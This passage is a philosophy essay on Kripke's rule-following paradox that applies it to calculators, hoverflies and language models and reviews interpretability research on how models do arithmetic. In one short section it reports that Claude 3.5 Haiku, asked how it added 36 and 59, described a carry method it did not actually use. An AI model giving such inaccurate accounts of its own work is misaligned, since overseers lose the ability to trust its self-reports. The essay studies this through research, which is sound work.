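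Verheggen agrees with Hattiangadi that meaning chair by "chair" doesn't oblige anyone to do anything regardless of what they want. But she thinks a conditional "ought", one that depends on what a person wants, is essential to meaning, and she defends this against Alexander Miller. In Miller's example, telling someone that she ought to try Grimbly Hughes if she wants Oxford's largest grocer seems to convey only that Grimbly Hughes is the largest. He suggests that "if you want to tell the truth, you ought to apply 'chair' only to chairs" is no more normative.

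Verheggen replies that Grimbly Hughes would still be the largest grocer if nobody wanted to go there, but a speaker who no longer cared what she meant by "chair" would no longer mean chair by it. The speaker's commitment to using the word in a certain way is part of what gives it its meaning.

Miller also compares meaning with promising. If someone has promised to visit a friend in Chicago as soon as it is sunny, she can't cancel the promise by losing interest when the sun comes out. Similarly, a speaker who has given a word its meaning may not be able to undo this by becoming indifferent to it. Verheggen answers that a promise to a friend binds a person whatever she now wants, but the meaning of a word does not. If a speaker no longer wants to follow the conditions that governed her use of "sunny", the word stops meaning sunny for her.

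This can't be true of every change in what a speaker wants. A dishonest dealer who sells a broken stool as "a good chair" doesn't want to apply the words correctly, but his lie works only because he still means chair by "chair". Verheggen can say he still accepts the conditions that govern the word and only wants other people to believe the stool meets them. On her view, then, this acceptance must be what matters, not a wish to speak truly. A dispositionalist might try to include it among the dealer's dispositions, but Verheggen doesn't think any description that avoids talk of meaning could capture it.

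### A sense of what fits

Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, looks for a middle way between reducing meaning to dispositions and refusing to explain it at all. She imagines a child who has learned to count by twos only by listening to other people. When the child says 42 after 40, someone asks whether she should have said 43 instead. The child is puzzled and insists that 42 comes next, though she can't say what going from 40 to 42 has in common with going from 38 to 40. She has never thought of herself as adding two.

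In Ginsborg's view, the child takes 42 to be appropriate to the numbers she has said so far, without appealing to any rule. Ginsborg calls this *primitive normativity*. She thinks the woman can likewise claim that "125" fits her earlier answers before she knows what she meant by "+", and that this attitude helps explain how she can mean anything by the sign. Kripke assumes the reverse order, in which the woman has to know what she meant before she can claim that she ought to say "125".

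Ginsborg thinks the child says 42 because of a natural tendency, not because of the attitude. She compares the child with a parrot that has learned to say "green" when it sees something green. Even if all the objects in its training were green, opaque and inedible, a typical parrot will also say "green" when it sees a translucent green cup or a green apple. Its training didn't determine this, so the parrot must have a natural tendency to go on in one way and not another. Children have such tendencies too, but the child, unlike the parrot, also takes what she says to fit.

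Ginsborg then adds this attitude to the dispositional formula. A woman means addition by "+" if she is disposed to give the sum and, in doing so, to regard her answer as appropriate given how she has used the sign before. If she forgets to carry and says "115", she has failed to give the answer she was disposed to *regard as appropriate*, not just the one she was disposed to give. Ginsborg thinks this is enough to make her answer a mistake, whereas salt that doesn't dissolve has made no mistake.

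Ginsborg's account deals well with Anna, but it helps less with the objections about long sums and systematic errors, because she assumes in the paper that dispositionalists can answer both. Miller argues in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* (2019) that her answer to the problem of long sums is inadequate. He also thinks she is wrong to deny that speakers' understanding of a word guides how they use it.

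When Ruth writes 3,274, she has as strong a sense as anyone that her answer fits. If this is what she is disposed to say and to regard as appropriate, then on Ginsborg's account she doesn't mean addition, and her answer is correct given what she does mean. But Ginsborg distinguishes what is correct given someone's meaning from what is appropriate given her past use. Ginsborg considers a woman who means quus and has so far added only small numbers. For this woman, "5" is the correct answer to 68 + 57, but "125" is still the appropriate way to go on from her earlier answers. By the same reasoning, if Ruth has added only short numbers until now, she ought in the primitive sense to answer 4,284, even though 3,274 is correct given what she means.

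This explains why Ruth can seem to have gone wrong even if we grant that she means something else. But who decides what fits? Ginsborg compares a child who finds it obvious that 42 comes after 40 with one who finds it just as obvious that 43 does. She denies that they are equally entitled to their claims, because our intuition that 42 is appropriate outweighs the theoretical thought that their positions are alike. Most people share that intuition, but the second child doesn't. Unless something about the earlier numbers makes 42 appropriate apart from anyone's intuition, we are judging that child by our standard and not the child's own.

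An adding machine can have every disposition in the simple formula, so on the simple view it could mean addition by "+" and have its own standard of correctness. On Ginsborg's account, it would also have to regard its answers as fitting the ones it had given before. Otherwise it would be in the same position as the parrot, however reliably it gave the sum.

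## Can design or training give a machine its standard?

A pocket calculator was designed to add, and that seems to be enough to make "5" a wrong answer to 68 + 57, even though the calculator doesn't regard its answers as fitting the ones it gave before. If a designer's purpose can give a calculator a standard of correctness, training might do the same for a language model. But the calculator's standard may belong only to the people who made it.

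Wittgenstein remarks in §193 that people use a machine as a symbol for one particular way of moving. Gandon (2019), in *Die Machine als Symbol ihrer Wirkungsweise*, traces the remark to kinematics, a theory of machines that Wittgenstein met when he trained as an engineer. Suppose an engineer draws a crank that drives a piston. In kinematics she assumes that the parts are perfectly rigid, so she can work out where the piston must be for any position of the crank, much as she would prove a theorem in geometry. If the steel crank in the workshop bends and the piston stops short, this doesn't refute her, because she wasn't predicting what that piece of steel would do.

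A designer's drawing sets a standard that the steel machine built from it can fail to meet. Kripke takes Wittgenstein to be contrasting a program with the hardware that runs it. Gandon thinks Wittgenstein had pistons in mind, not computers, but agrees that Wittgenstein was contrasting what follows from a rule with what happens to a physical object.

### Breaking down and being wrong

Alan Turing distinguished two kinds of machine error in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). A machine makes an *error of functioning* when a mechanical or electrical fault stops it from behaving as its designers intended. It makes an *error of conclusion* when people attach a meaning to its output and the output is false. A machine that repeatedly typed "0 = 1" would be making errors of conclusion even if it had no fault.

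In 1994, users of Intel's Pentium processor found that it divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and got about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel had left five entries out of a table that the chip used for division. This was an error of conclusion without an error of functioning, since nothing in the chip had broken and every chip did what its circuits made it do.

Under Turing's definitions, designers' intentions determine what counts as a fault, and an output is false only if it means something. If designers and users supply the intentions and the meaning, both standards of error come from them and not from the machine.

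### A calculator that fell from the sky

Kripke argued that nothing about a physical machine, considered apart from people, determines which function it computes or when it has broken down. He developed the argument in lectures in 1984, and *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) explains it from a transcript. He was attacking functionalism, the view that mental states are like the states of a program, which could run on many kinds of hardware.

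A machine with a fixed amount of memory can add numbers of any length if it receives them one column at a time, because it only has to remember the carry. Kripke points out that no such machine can multiply numbers of every length. So when we say that a calculator multiplies, we aren't describing what it would do with every pair of numbers. Burgess's counterpart of quus is "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below some number *N* that is too large for anyone to enter, and 0 otherwise.

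Kripke rejects the reply that the calculator *would* multiply larger numbers if it had more memory and didn't break down, because, he argues, breaking down isn't a physical property like mass. A machine breaks down when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, so it can break down only as a multiplier, or as a nultiplier. A sticking gear may be a fault in a machine that runs one program and a correct step in a machine that runs another. We rarely notice this because we usually know who built a machine and why, but if a calculator fell from the sky, there would be no designer to ask.

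Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, puts the argument in terms of plus and quus. Several readers of his blog replied that an engineer could open the machine to see which it computes. They have a point, because a machine that computes quus needs a part that compares numbers with 57, and an ordinary adding circuit has no such part. We can learn a great deal from the wiring about what the machine will do, but not which of its results are failures. Another reader mentions a Texas Instruments calculator that shows "Error" when a number is too large for it. It may have failed to add, or it may have done what a calculator with a small display should do, just as a fuse does its job by burning out.

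Stabler (1987) replied in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* that the standard account of physical computation needs only a minor elaboration to avoid Kripke's criticisms without becoming circular. To succeed, such a reply has to describe how a machine normally works without mentioning the function it computes. An engineer can partly do this by listing the temperatures and voltages at which each transistor switches reliably, then working out what the machine would show if its parts stayed within those limits and it had all the memory it needed.

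Jeff Buechner, a philosopher who has defended Kripke's argument, would not accept this. Feser reports his objection that saying the machine would have shown "125" had it not malfunctioned already assumes that it is an adding machine. The engineer's list doesn't contain the word "malfunction", but we can still ask why those limits are the normal ones. The metal strip in an old thermostat is supposed to bend when it gets hot and a crank is not, but the physics of hot metal doesn't explain this difference.

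*Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (Buechner 2018) extends Kripke's argument against functionalism to computers in general. Each step a machine takes could be a normal step in computing one function or a breakdown in computing another. Even if we allow only one kind of breakdown, the number of candidate functions doubles with every step, so after 20 steps there are 1,048,576.

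Buechner's objection resembles Guardo's question of why one disposition should have authority over another. For a calculator, the obvious source of that authority is what people want from it. Buechner notes that we would then have to decide which user determines what a computer is computing, and he leaves that question open.

### Where the standard lies in computing

Philosophers of computing call a computer's errors *miscomputation*, and they usually locate the standard in a design or a function. Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero classify errors by the stage at which they occur. The specification may misstate the customer's needs, the algorithm may not meet the specification, or the code may not implement the algorithm correctly. The hardware may also fail to execute sound code. The missing entries in the Pentium's table were a mistake by the people who made the chip, so on this classification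 the standard for the chip is what they intended to build.

In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) distinguish *dysfunction*, in which an artefact doesn't do what it is supposed to, from *misfunction*, in which it may work as intended but also has unwanted effects. They argue that software, considered as a type rather than as a particular copy, can't dysfunction. A particular pump can wear out even if its design is sound, but a program considered as a type is only a design, so it has nothing that could wear out.

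Gualtiero Piccinini's "mechanistic" account depends less on designers. On this account, a mechanism computes if computing is its function, and it miscomputes when it fails to perform that function. Coelho Mollo argues in *Against computational perspectivalism* that Piccinini's version relies crucially on natural teleology, the idea that things in nature have functions. A brain could then have a standard for its computations even though nobody designed it. A calculator has its function because it regularly helps people do what they want, so its standard still depends on them.

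Even when nothing goes wrong, we may need to know a machine's function to say what it computes. Suppose a device has two inputs and one output, each of which can be at a low, medium or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If we count only high as "true", the device computes AND, because the output is true only when both inputs are. If we also count medium as "true", it computes OR, because the output is true when either input is. *Teleofunction in the service of computational individuation* proposes settling such doubts by looking at what the device does for the larger system it belongs to. If it is in a lift whose motor starts only on a high voltage, and a high input means that a door is fully shut, it computes AND.

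### The hoverfly

Ruth Millikan argues that a creature can fail to follow a rule even if nobody designed it and nobody is checking. In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990), she describes the male hoverfly, which hovers until a female passes and then darts off to intercept her. He can't fly straight at her, because she will have moved on by the time he arrives. The turn he needs depends on how fast her image moves across his retina. It includes a correction, in degrees, of about one tenth of the image's speed in degrees per second, so an image moving at 100 degrees a second requires a correction of about 10 degrees.

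Males that turned in this way caught females and left offspring, which is why male hoverflies now have nervous systems that produce such turns. For Millikan, this history gives the male's nervous system the function of following the rule. A male with a damaged eye who turns 20 degrees too far has failed to follow it, although he doesn't know the rule and no other hoverfly corrects him. Millikan can say that even a male disposed to turn too far every time is following the old rule badly, whereas on the simple dispositional view he would be following a different rule, as Smith, who never carries, would be.

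Burgess denies that natural selection gives anything a purpose. In his view, a Darwinian can say that the heart moves blood, but not that this is what the heart is for. Millikan needs only a modest sense of "for", in which hearts are for moving blood because earlier hearts moved blood and that helps explain why hearts exist today. This is much less than a designer's purpose, but it is enough to distinguish hearts that do their job from hearts that fail, which is all a minimal standard requires.

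Buechner raises a more troublesome sceptical objection. He argues that for any program natural selection might have given us, another would have had the same survival value, so the biological facts don't determine which one we have. Suppose no image has ever crossed a male hoverfly's retina at between 500 and 501 degrees a second. A rule of flying backwards when an image moves at those speeds, and otherwise doing what Millikan's rule requires, fits every success in the history of his species.

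Millikan considers a quus-like rule of this sort and replies that it doesn't explain why earlier males caught females. They succeeded because their turns suited the females' speed and direction, and the clause about flying backwards plays no part in that explanation. Her reply goes further than Burge's similar point about vision, because she takes a function to be whatever explains why the mechanism survived.

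The sceptic can still ask what makes one explanation better than the other, apart from our preference for it. Lewis's natural properties might be the answer. Burgess compares them to the planes along which a crystal will split even if the cutter's taps are weak and inaccurate. But he finds the idea so strange that he can respond only with an "incredulous stare".

The hoverfly's function is also uncertain in a more ordinary way. A male that chases a flicked pea has made a mistake if his function is to chase females, but not if it is to chase small moving specks. Millikan can answer that chasing specks helped his ancestors only when the specks were females. This seems right, though it means we have to identify the function by what made the behaviour useful rather than by what triggers it.

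Millikan needs a further step to explain what people mean by "+", because nobody's ancestors survived by adding trillion-digit numbers. She argues that evolved abilities to learn can give individuals purposes that no earlier member of the species had. If so, training might also give purposes to machines.

### What training rewards

Developers first *pretrain* a language model on a large amount of text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word (or "token", which may be only part of a word). A training program then adjusts the model's *weights*, its internal numbers, to make the word that actually came next more probable. In *human-preference training*, people compare the model's answers, and further adjustments make the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Developers also write specifications of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec.

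Unlike natural selection, training involves no reproduction, and a developer usually adjusts one model instead of choosing among many. But adjustments that improve the score tend to last, so part of a model may work as it does because working that way improved earlier predictions or answers. Natural selection also explains traits by their past effects, and this is the feature of it that matters most to Millikan's account.

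Pretraining, preference training and the written specification usually favour the same answer. They can disagree about a popular misconception. Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "A goldfish remembers things for a few ...", and 80% of such sentences in the training text continue with "seconds" and 20% with "months". Goldfish can in fact remember things for months. If the model gives "seconds" a probability of *p* and "months" the rest, its average penalty in pretraining is

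$$L(p) = -0.8 \ln p - 0.2 \ln (1-p)$$

The average penalty is lowest, at about 0.50, when *p* is 0.8. A model that gave "seconds" a probability of only 0.05 would have an average penalty of about 2.41, so pretraining would push it back towards the misconception. This standard applies to the probabilities and not to any word the model produces, so a model with *p* at 0.8 has predicted as well as it could, whichever word it then writes.

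Suppose that three quarters of the people who compare the answers also believe that goldfish forget everything within seconds, and so choose "seconds". Preference training will then make the false answer even more likely. The developer's specification requires true answers, so by that standard only "months" is correct.

The specification is the easiest of the three standards to classify: it is borrowed, except to the extent that the developer has trained the model on it. If the developer deleted the sentence about truth and did nothing else, "seconds" would no longer violate the specification, though the model would not have changed. The model's training history, by contrast, is a fact about the model that nobody can edit afterwards. People chose the text and the raters, but that doesn't make the result borrowed, just as a sheepdog's herding instinct is its own even though shepherds chose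 which dogs to breed.

So if Millikan is right, predicting text and pleasing raters could both be the model's own standards. But they are standards for success at a task, which is different from using a word correctly. The dealer who calls a broken stool "a good chair" succeeds when the customer buys it, but what he said is still false. Similarly, the model's answer "seconds" may meet both standards and still be false of goldfish. Whether the model has made a mistake about goldfish by a standard of its own depends on what makes its word "goldfish" apply to goldfish.

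### How a model's words could refer

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch argues that a model inherits reference from its training data. He starts from Kripke's theory that a name refers through a chain of speakers leading back to its bearer. Someone who believes only that Einstein invented the atomic bomb can still refer to Einstein, because he got the name from people who referred to him. Koch thinks training continues such chains, and he extends the argument to words such as "goldfish", whose reference people fix partly by examples. He assumes that models have no mental states and asks what their words refer to, not what the models intend to refer to.

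On Koch's view, "A goldfish remembers things for a few seconds" is about goldfish, so it is false. The standard may also be the model's own, since the facts that matter are about the model's history. The model got its reference from other speakers, but so do most people who use a name. But a model can inherit only the meanings people have, so if nothing settles whether people mean tables or tabairs by "table", nothing in the training text will settle it for the model.

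The essay *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training uses text only as evidence of which words follow which, not as sentences about anything. It compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where it makes no difference that Kant meant something by his words. It concludes that a model's words refer because its designers intended it to produce true and relevant answers. A thermostat has no intentions either, but its makers built it to display the true temperature.

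The essay supports its description of training partly with ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak evidence. It also compares training to counting occurrences of "and", but training produces a system that goes on to use words much as people used them, rather than a number. The essay itself accepts that an accidental duplicate of a model, with no human text in its past, wouldn't be stating truths.

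To see how the two views differ, suppose an engineer trains a model only to test a new chip and doesn't care what it writes. By chance, she uses the same text and procedure as a company that wants truthful answers, and the two models come out identical. On Koch's view, both can refer to goldfish. If reference comes from designers' intentions, only the company's model can, and its standard is borrowed from the company. It is hard to see why the engineer's indifference should matter so much when everything else about the two models is the same, including their connection to people who have seen goldfish.

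In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière offer an account closer to Millikan's. They argue that a state inside a model can be about something in the world if training gave it the function of carrying information about that thing. They think preference training can give a state this function because people reward answers for matching the facts, and that pretraining alone may do so in limited domains.

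Arithmetic shows how this might work. Most sums in books are right, and many of the sums a model has to predict are new to it. If it develops a part that adds the digits and carries, its predictions improve because the part gives correct totals, so giving correct totals is plausibly what the part is for. Developers also train models on problems that a program can check, which rewards correct totals more directly. If the part later drops a carry and the model writes "115" for 68 + 57, the part has failed by a standard that training gave it.

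The goldfish case is harder for this account. A hoverfly chases specks because some of them are females, and a model that gives true answers in preference training does so because raters usually approve of them. Training rewards approval even when raters approve of a falsehood, so truth seems to matter only as a means to approval, just as specks matter only because some are females. Mollo and Millière can reply that the hoverfly's eye has the function of tracking movement even though only offspring matter in the end, and that parts of a model can likewise have the function of tracking facts. But this reply works only where tracking the facts helped the model win approval, and in the goldfish example it would have helped more to track what people say about goldfish.

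So a model may have its own standard for sums but lack the same kind of standard for questions about goldfish memory. If Koch is right, the model's word "goldfish" still applies to goldfish, and its answer is false by a standard of its own, even though training never gave it the function of getting that answer right.

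## How can we tell which rule a language model is following?

If training has given a language model a part that adds digits and carries, a dropped carry is a mistake by the model's own standard. Another model might have learned a method that only works for short numbers, and it could write the same wrong answer while doing what it learned to do. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by testing models on unfamiliar sums and examining the calculations inside them.

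### Larger numbers and longer sums

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) uses Kripke's argument to criticize benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to measure their models. The model's training text corresponds to the woman's past sums. A benchmark adds only finitely many cases, so even a perfect score doesn't rule out that the model is following a rule like quus. The paper proposes testing whether a model can extract a general rule from an example, and whether it can keep applying a rule as the cases grow.

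For the first of these tests, they took 214 problems from a widely used set of school mathematics questions and paired each with a new problem of the same form. In one pair, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. A laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, keeps back 53 and 89, and sells the rest for $17 each. One formula covers both:

$$(a-b-c)\,d: \qquad (16-3-4)\times 2 = 18 \qquad (347-53-89)\times 17 = 3{,}485$$

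The model writes a formula for the first problem, then applies it to the numbers in the second. When two Alibaba models answered the second problems directly, Qwen3-32B scored 91.6% and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 90.2%. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%. A benchmark that recorded only direct answers would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

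The researchers then raised the largest number in each of the second problems to 13 digits. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 43.5%, and that of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although both still wrote the right formula for most problems. Qwen3-32B wrote 191 correct formulas in each condition, but followed them with the right answer in 181 cases with the ordinary numbers and only 90 with the large ones.

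Most of the fall in Qwen3-32B's score probably comes from the difficulty of calculating with very large numbers, rather than from an inability to carry a stated rule over to a new case. In a control experiment, the researchers gave it the same large numbers with their roles labelled and didn't ask it to use a formula of its own, and it still scored only 45.3%.

Barman and colleagues tested whether a model can keep applying a rule by giving it the school method for addition, which works one column at a time. The model adds the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, writes the resulting digit in front of the answer so far, and removes the digits it has used. The prompt asked the model to record every step before giving the sum. A longer sum needs more steps, but each step is just as easy.

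Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to zero. More surprisingly, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. (An appendix says that even a more lenient comparison found no correct execution, which is hard to reconcile with the 24. On either count, most of the correct sums lacked one.)

Across all the lengths tested, Qwen3-32B removed the last digits correctly in more than 99.9% of steps, but it wrote the correct carry in only 49.4%, about as often as if it had always written 0. For 55,900 + 40,560, its recorded steps led to 100,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96,460. Only 28 of its 594 correct answers matched the result of its recorded steps.

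So the rule in the prompt doesn't explain most of these answers, although supplying it helped. At 35 digits, Qwen3-32B scored 39% with the rule, 26% when asked only for the sum, and 14% when asked to work step by step in its own way.

A model can also give the answer a rule requires because it would have given that answer without the rule. *Beyond Instruction Following* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by replacing true rules with false ones and changing the expected answers to match. On puzzles about family relations, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 81% with the true rules and 37.5% with the false ones. If it had relied only on the rules it was given, it should have done about equally well with both. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with the false rules on the same puzzles, so not every model does worse when the rules are false.

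Barman and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. The largest has 70 billion weights. They switched off the mode in which the Qwen models reason at length before answering, and they acknowledge that models with other training, or with tools, might handle longer sums. We therefore can't tell from their figures where the strongest models of 2026 would begin to fail.

### Failing to add, or doing something else?

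Barman and colleagues expect a system that has learned the rule for addition to get worse only gradually as sums grow, because of limits such as memory. They take a sudden collapse as a sign that it learned something narrower. We can roughly check which of these happened. Suppose a model has the same small chance of a slip in every column. A 35-digit sum has seven times as many columns as a five-digit sum, so we should raise the five-digit accuracy to the seventh power:

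$$0.90^{7} \approx 0.48 \qquad\qquad 0.82^{7} \approx 0.25$$

Qwen3-32B's actual accuracy of 39% is not far below the predicted 48%, but Llama-3.1-70B's 0% is far below the predicted 25%. By this test, Llama's accuracy collapsed, while Qwen3-32B's errors look more like occasional slips. However, the calculation covers only how fast accuracy falls, and Qwen3-32B's recorded steps give us little reason to think it was really working column by column.

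The clearest collapses came from smaller models to which the researchers gave extra training in addition.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy within that range | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column labels | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

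We would naturally say that Lucie-7B fails to add 34-digit numbers, but we could also say that it successfully computes a different function, one that nearly always matches addition up to 30 digits and rarely does beyond that. Kripke made up his example of such a function, quus, but Lucie-7B really is disposed to answer in this way. On the simplest dispositional view, the rule a model follows is whatever function it is disposed to compute, so Lucie-7B has made no mistake.

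We can't use the accuracy figures to choose between these descriptions, because they don't include the wrong answers themselves. Imagine two models that learned to add numbers of up to 30 digits and get every sum of 34-digit numbers wrong. One always correctly adds just the last 30 digits of each number. The other's wrong answers have no pattern that we can find. Both score zero, but we can predict the first model's answer to a new sum, which is a good reason to think it is following some rule. The second looks much more like a model that has broken down.

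Even the first model might be unable to read numbers longer than 30 digits, rather than have a different rule for "+". Someone who misaligns the columns when copying a long sum, then adds each column correctly, gets the wrong total, but we wouldn't say they mean something else by addition.

The column labels in the last row of the table mark which column each digit belongs to but give no information about carrying. Qwen3-0.6B scored 34.2% on the longest sums with the labels and 0% without them, so lining up the digits was probably a large part of its difficulty. The version with labels was trained separately, so we can't infer that the ordinary version already knew how to carry. Barman and colleagues accept that longer sums test both whether a model can represent long numbers and whether it can apply the procedure to them.

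They also say that such failures reinforce Kripke's point, but that seems wrong to me. Kripke's sceptic questions whether even people who add perfectly are following the rule for addition, so he would also question a model that got every 35-digit sum right.

### A network that learned to add in a circle

Since models can reach right answers by different methods, researchers have also looked inside the models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this work, the best-understood setting is one in which small networks first memorise their examples and much later learn to generalise.

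In the standard example, from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small network on addition "modulo 113", which works like a clock with 113 hours. The sum 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 past a full turn, so the answer is 13. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the researchers gave the network examples but not the rule. It soon answered all its training examples correctly but did badly on other sums. After much more training, it learned to do those too.

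Before and after this change, the network gave the same answers to every sum it had trained on. Someone who had only those answers could not tell the two stages apart, just as Kripke's sceptic cannot tell plus from quus. The difference was internal. The early network had memorised its examples, while the later one had a general method, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as turning numbers into rotations and combining them.

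The network represents *a* and *b* as angles, *wa* and *wb*, where *w* is a whole number *k* of 113ths of a turn. It then uses identities from school trigonometry to find the angle of the sum, for instance

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

Each possible answer *c* gets a score, which is highest when *c* is the correct remainder:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

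One value of *k* would not be enough. If *k* is 1, the correct answer to 55 + 71 scores 1 and its neighbour 14 scores 0.998, so a little noise could reverse their order. If *k* is 40, the correct answer still scores 1 but 14 scores about −0.61. The network can separate the correct answer from all the others by adding the scores for several values of *k*.

The researchers checked this account by removing parts of the calculation at different stages of training. They measured how well the network did with only the important values of *k*, and then without them. They found that the general method was forming gradually while the network still seemed only to be memorising. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explains that the memorised answers interfere with the general method until further training removes them.

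For a while, the network contains both a part that memorises sums and a part that calculates them. If it gets a new sum wrong at this stage, we might say that the memorising part interfered with a correct calculation, or that this part did what it always does with an unfamiliar sum. We can observe both parts working and still not know which one sets the standard for a correct answer.

Millikan would look at why each part of the network is there. But training never rewarded the network for sums outside its examples, and memorising was enough to get the examples right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports an explanation in which the general method wins because it is more efficient under "weight decay", a pressure in training towards smaller weights. Millikan could still say that the general method got the examples right because it combined angles correctly, and that the same explanation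 applies to new sums. But the memorising part also helped for a time, so on her account it may have had a function of its own.

The method is nothing like what children learn at school, but this doesn't mean that the network follows a different rule. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that researchers have found networks doing this kind of addition by two algorithms, called "Clock" and "Pizza", which can give the same answers. A rule, in the sense that separates plus from quus, fixes which answers are correct, and there may be many ways to reach them.

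### How large models add

Language models that learned from ordinary text also turn out to use rotations. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, after extra training on sums of numbers up to 260. It got 99.74% of new sums right. Asked to add 15 and 93, some parts of the model favour all numbers near 108. Others favour all even numbers, or all numbers ending in 8. Only 108 does well on every count. ("Fourier features" are the repeating patterns that the model uses to represent such things as evenness or a last digit.)

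If this account is right, damaging one part of the calculation should cause a predictable kind of error. When the researchers removed the size-estimating patterns from one kind of layer, accuracy fell to 36%, and the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 while keeping the last digit right. When they removed the patterns for remainders from the other kind of layer, its answers were off by less than 6. The researchers couldn't look inside GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but every error those models made in their tests was a multiple of 10, which suggests that the models may add in a similar way.

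Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that this is only part of a less orderly mechanism. They examined four models, including Llama3-8B, on calculations with numbers up to 1,000. They found many neurons (single units in the network) that each respond to a simple pattern. One responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, so it makes 158 slightly more likely as the answer to 226 − 68. They classified 91% of the most important neurons this way. Disabling all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%.

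"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the language models it studied do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. Using memorised pieces doesn't by itself distinguish the models from people, because a child who adds in columns has also memorised what 8 + 7 makes. But the child can use the same few facts in every column, however long the sum. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 can't be reused in that way. If a model had only such neurons, its method wouldn't extend to much larger numbers, and it would be misleading to say that it meant addition but ran out of memory.

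The heuristics also help to explain some errors. Nikankin and colleagues found more relevant neurons for the problems the models got wrong than for those they got right, although they had first suspected there were too few. Together, however, these neurons pushed slightly less towards the right answer. The errors therefore look more like the same heuristics narrowly failing than like a separate rule for the failed problems. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the categories themselves, and that models which read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

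In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated that the answer was near 92. Another part computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these results gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. This isn't the procedure the researchers found, so we can't rely on a model's own account to learn which procedure it used.

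The researchers found that the part for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in text that doesn't look like a sum. One example was a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume came out in 1960. The year of publication is 1959 + 36, and the model predicted 1995. When they replaced this part with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is much better evidence of a general ability than another correct answer to a written sum, because the model applied the same arithmetic in a very different setting.

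*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with months. To work out which month is six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this rather than move round a circle from August to February, even though it represents the months in a circle. The researchers confirmed this by copying part of the model's internal state from the question about August into an ordinary sum, which made the model answer "14". They traced the addition largely to 28 neurons in one layer. Disabling these neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%.

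This method also let them investigate wrong answers. The model wrongly answers the question of which month comes twenty months after October, which is June. But when they copied its internal state into an ordinary sum, they could recover the correct total, 30. The correct total appeared in 63% of these tests on months questions the model had answered incorrectly. In such cases the model seems to have added correctly and then failed to turn the total into the right month, which we could not have learned from its answer alone. The researchers studied only one model and did not work out how it converts totals into months.

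### What a sceptic can still ask

Knowing the mechanism rules out many rival accounts. Llama-3.1-8B isn't simply recalling which month comes six months after August, or moving round a circle of twelve. The trained network for addition modulo 113 isn't looking up its answers in a table. We would know these facts about how the systems work even if nobody had tested the particular sum in dispute.

We can test that small network on every possible sum, because there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769. That leaves no untried sum on which it might turn out to be following something like quus. But suppose it gets three sums wrong. The function "addition modulo 113, except for these three" then fits all its answers. We might find that noise changed which answer scored highest in those three cases, and that no part of the network exists to produce the exceptions, which would be an excellent reason to call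 them errors. Kripke's sceptic would reply, as Buechner does about ordinary computers, that we have assumed which workings of the network count as noise.

With a large model, the sceptic can also question the description of the mechanism. The Anthropic researchers labelled the part for "6 and 9" after watching it on 10,000 sums of numbers below 100. Those sums don't rule out that it responds to these endings only in numbers below 100. The journal citation is evidence against this, since it involved 1959, but the sceptic can always suggest another explanation. We can test each one, and most would make the model's success in new settings a coincidence. We therefore have good grounds for rejecting them, similar to our grounds for thinking that our neighbours mean addition.

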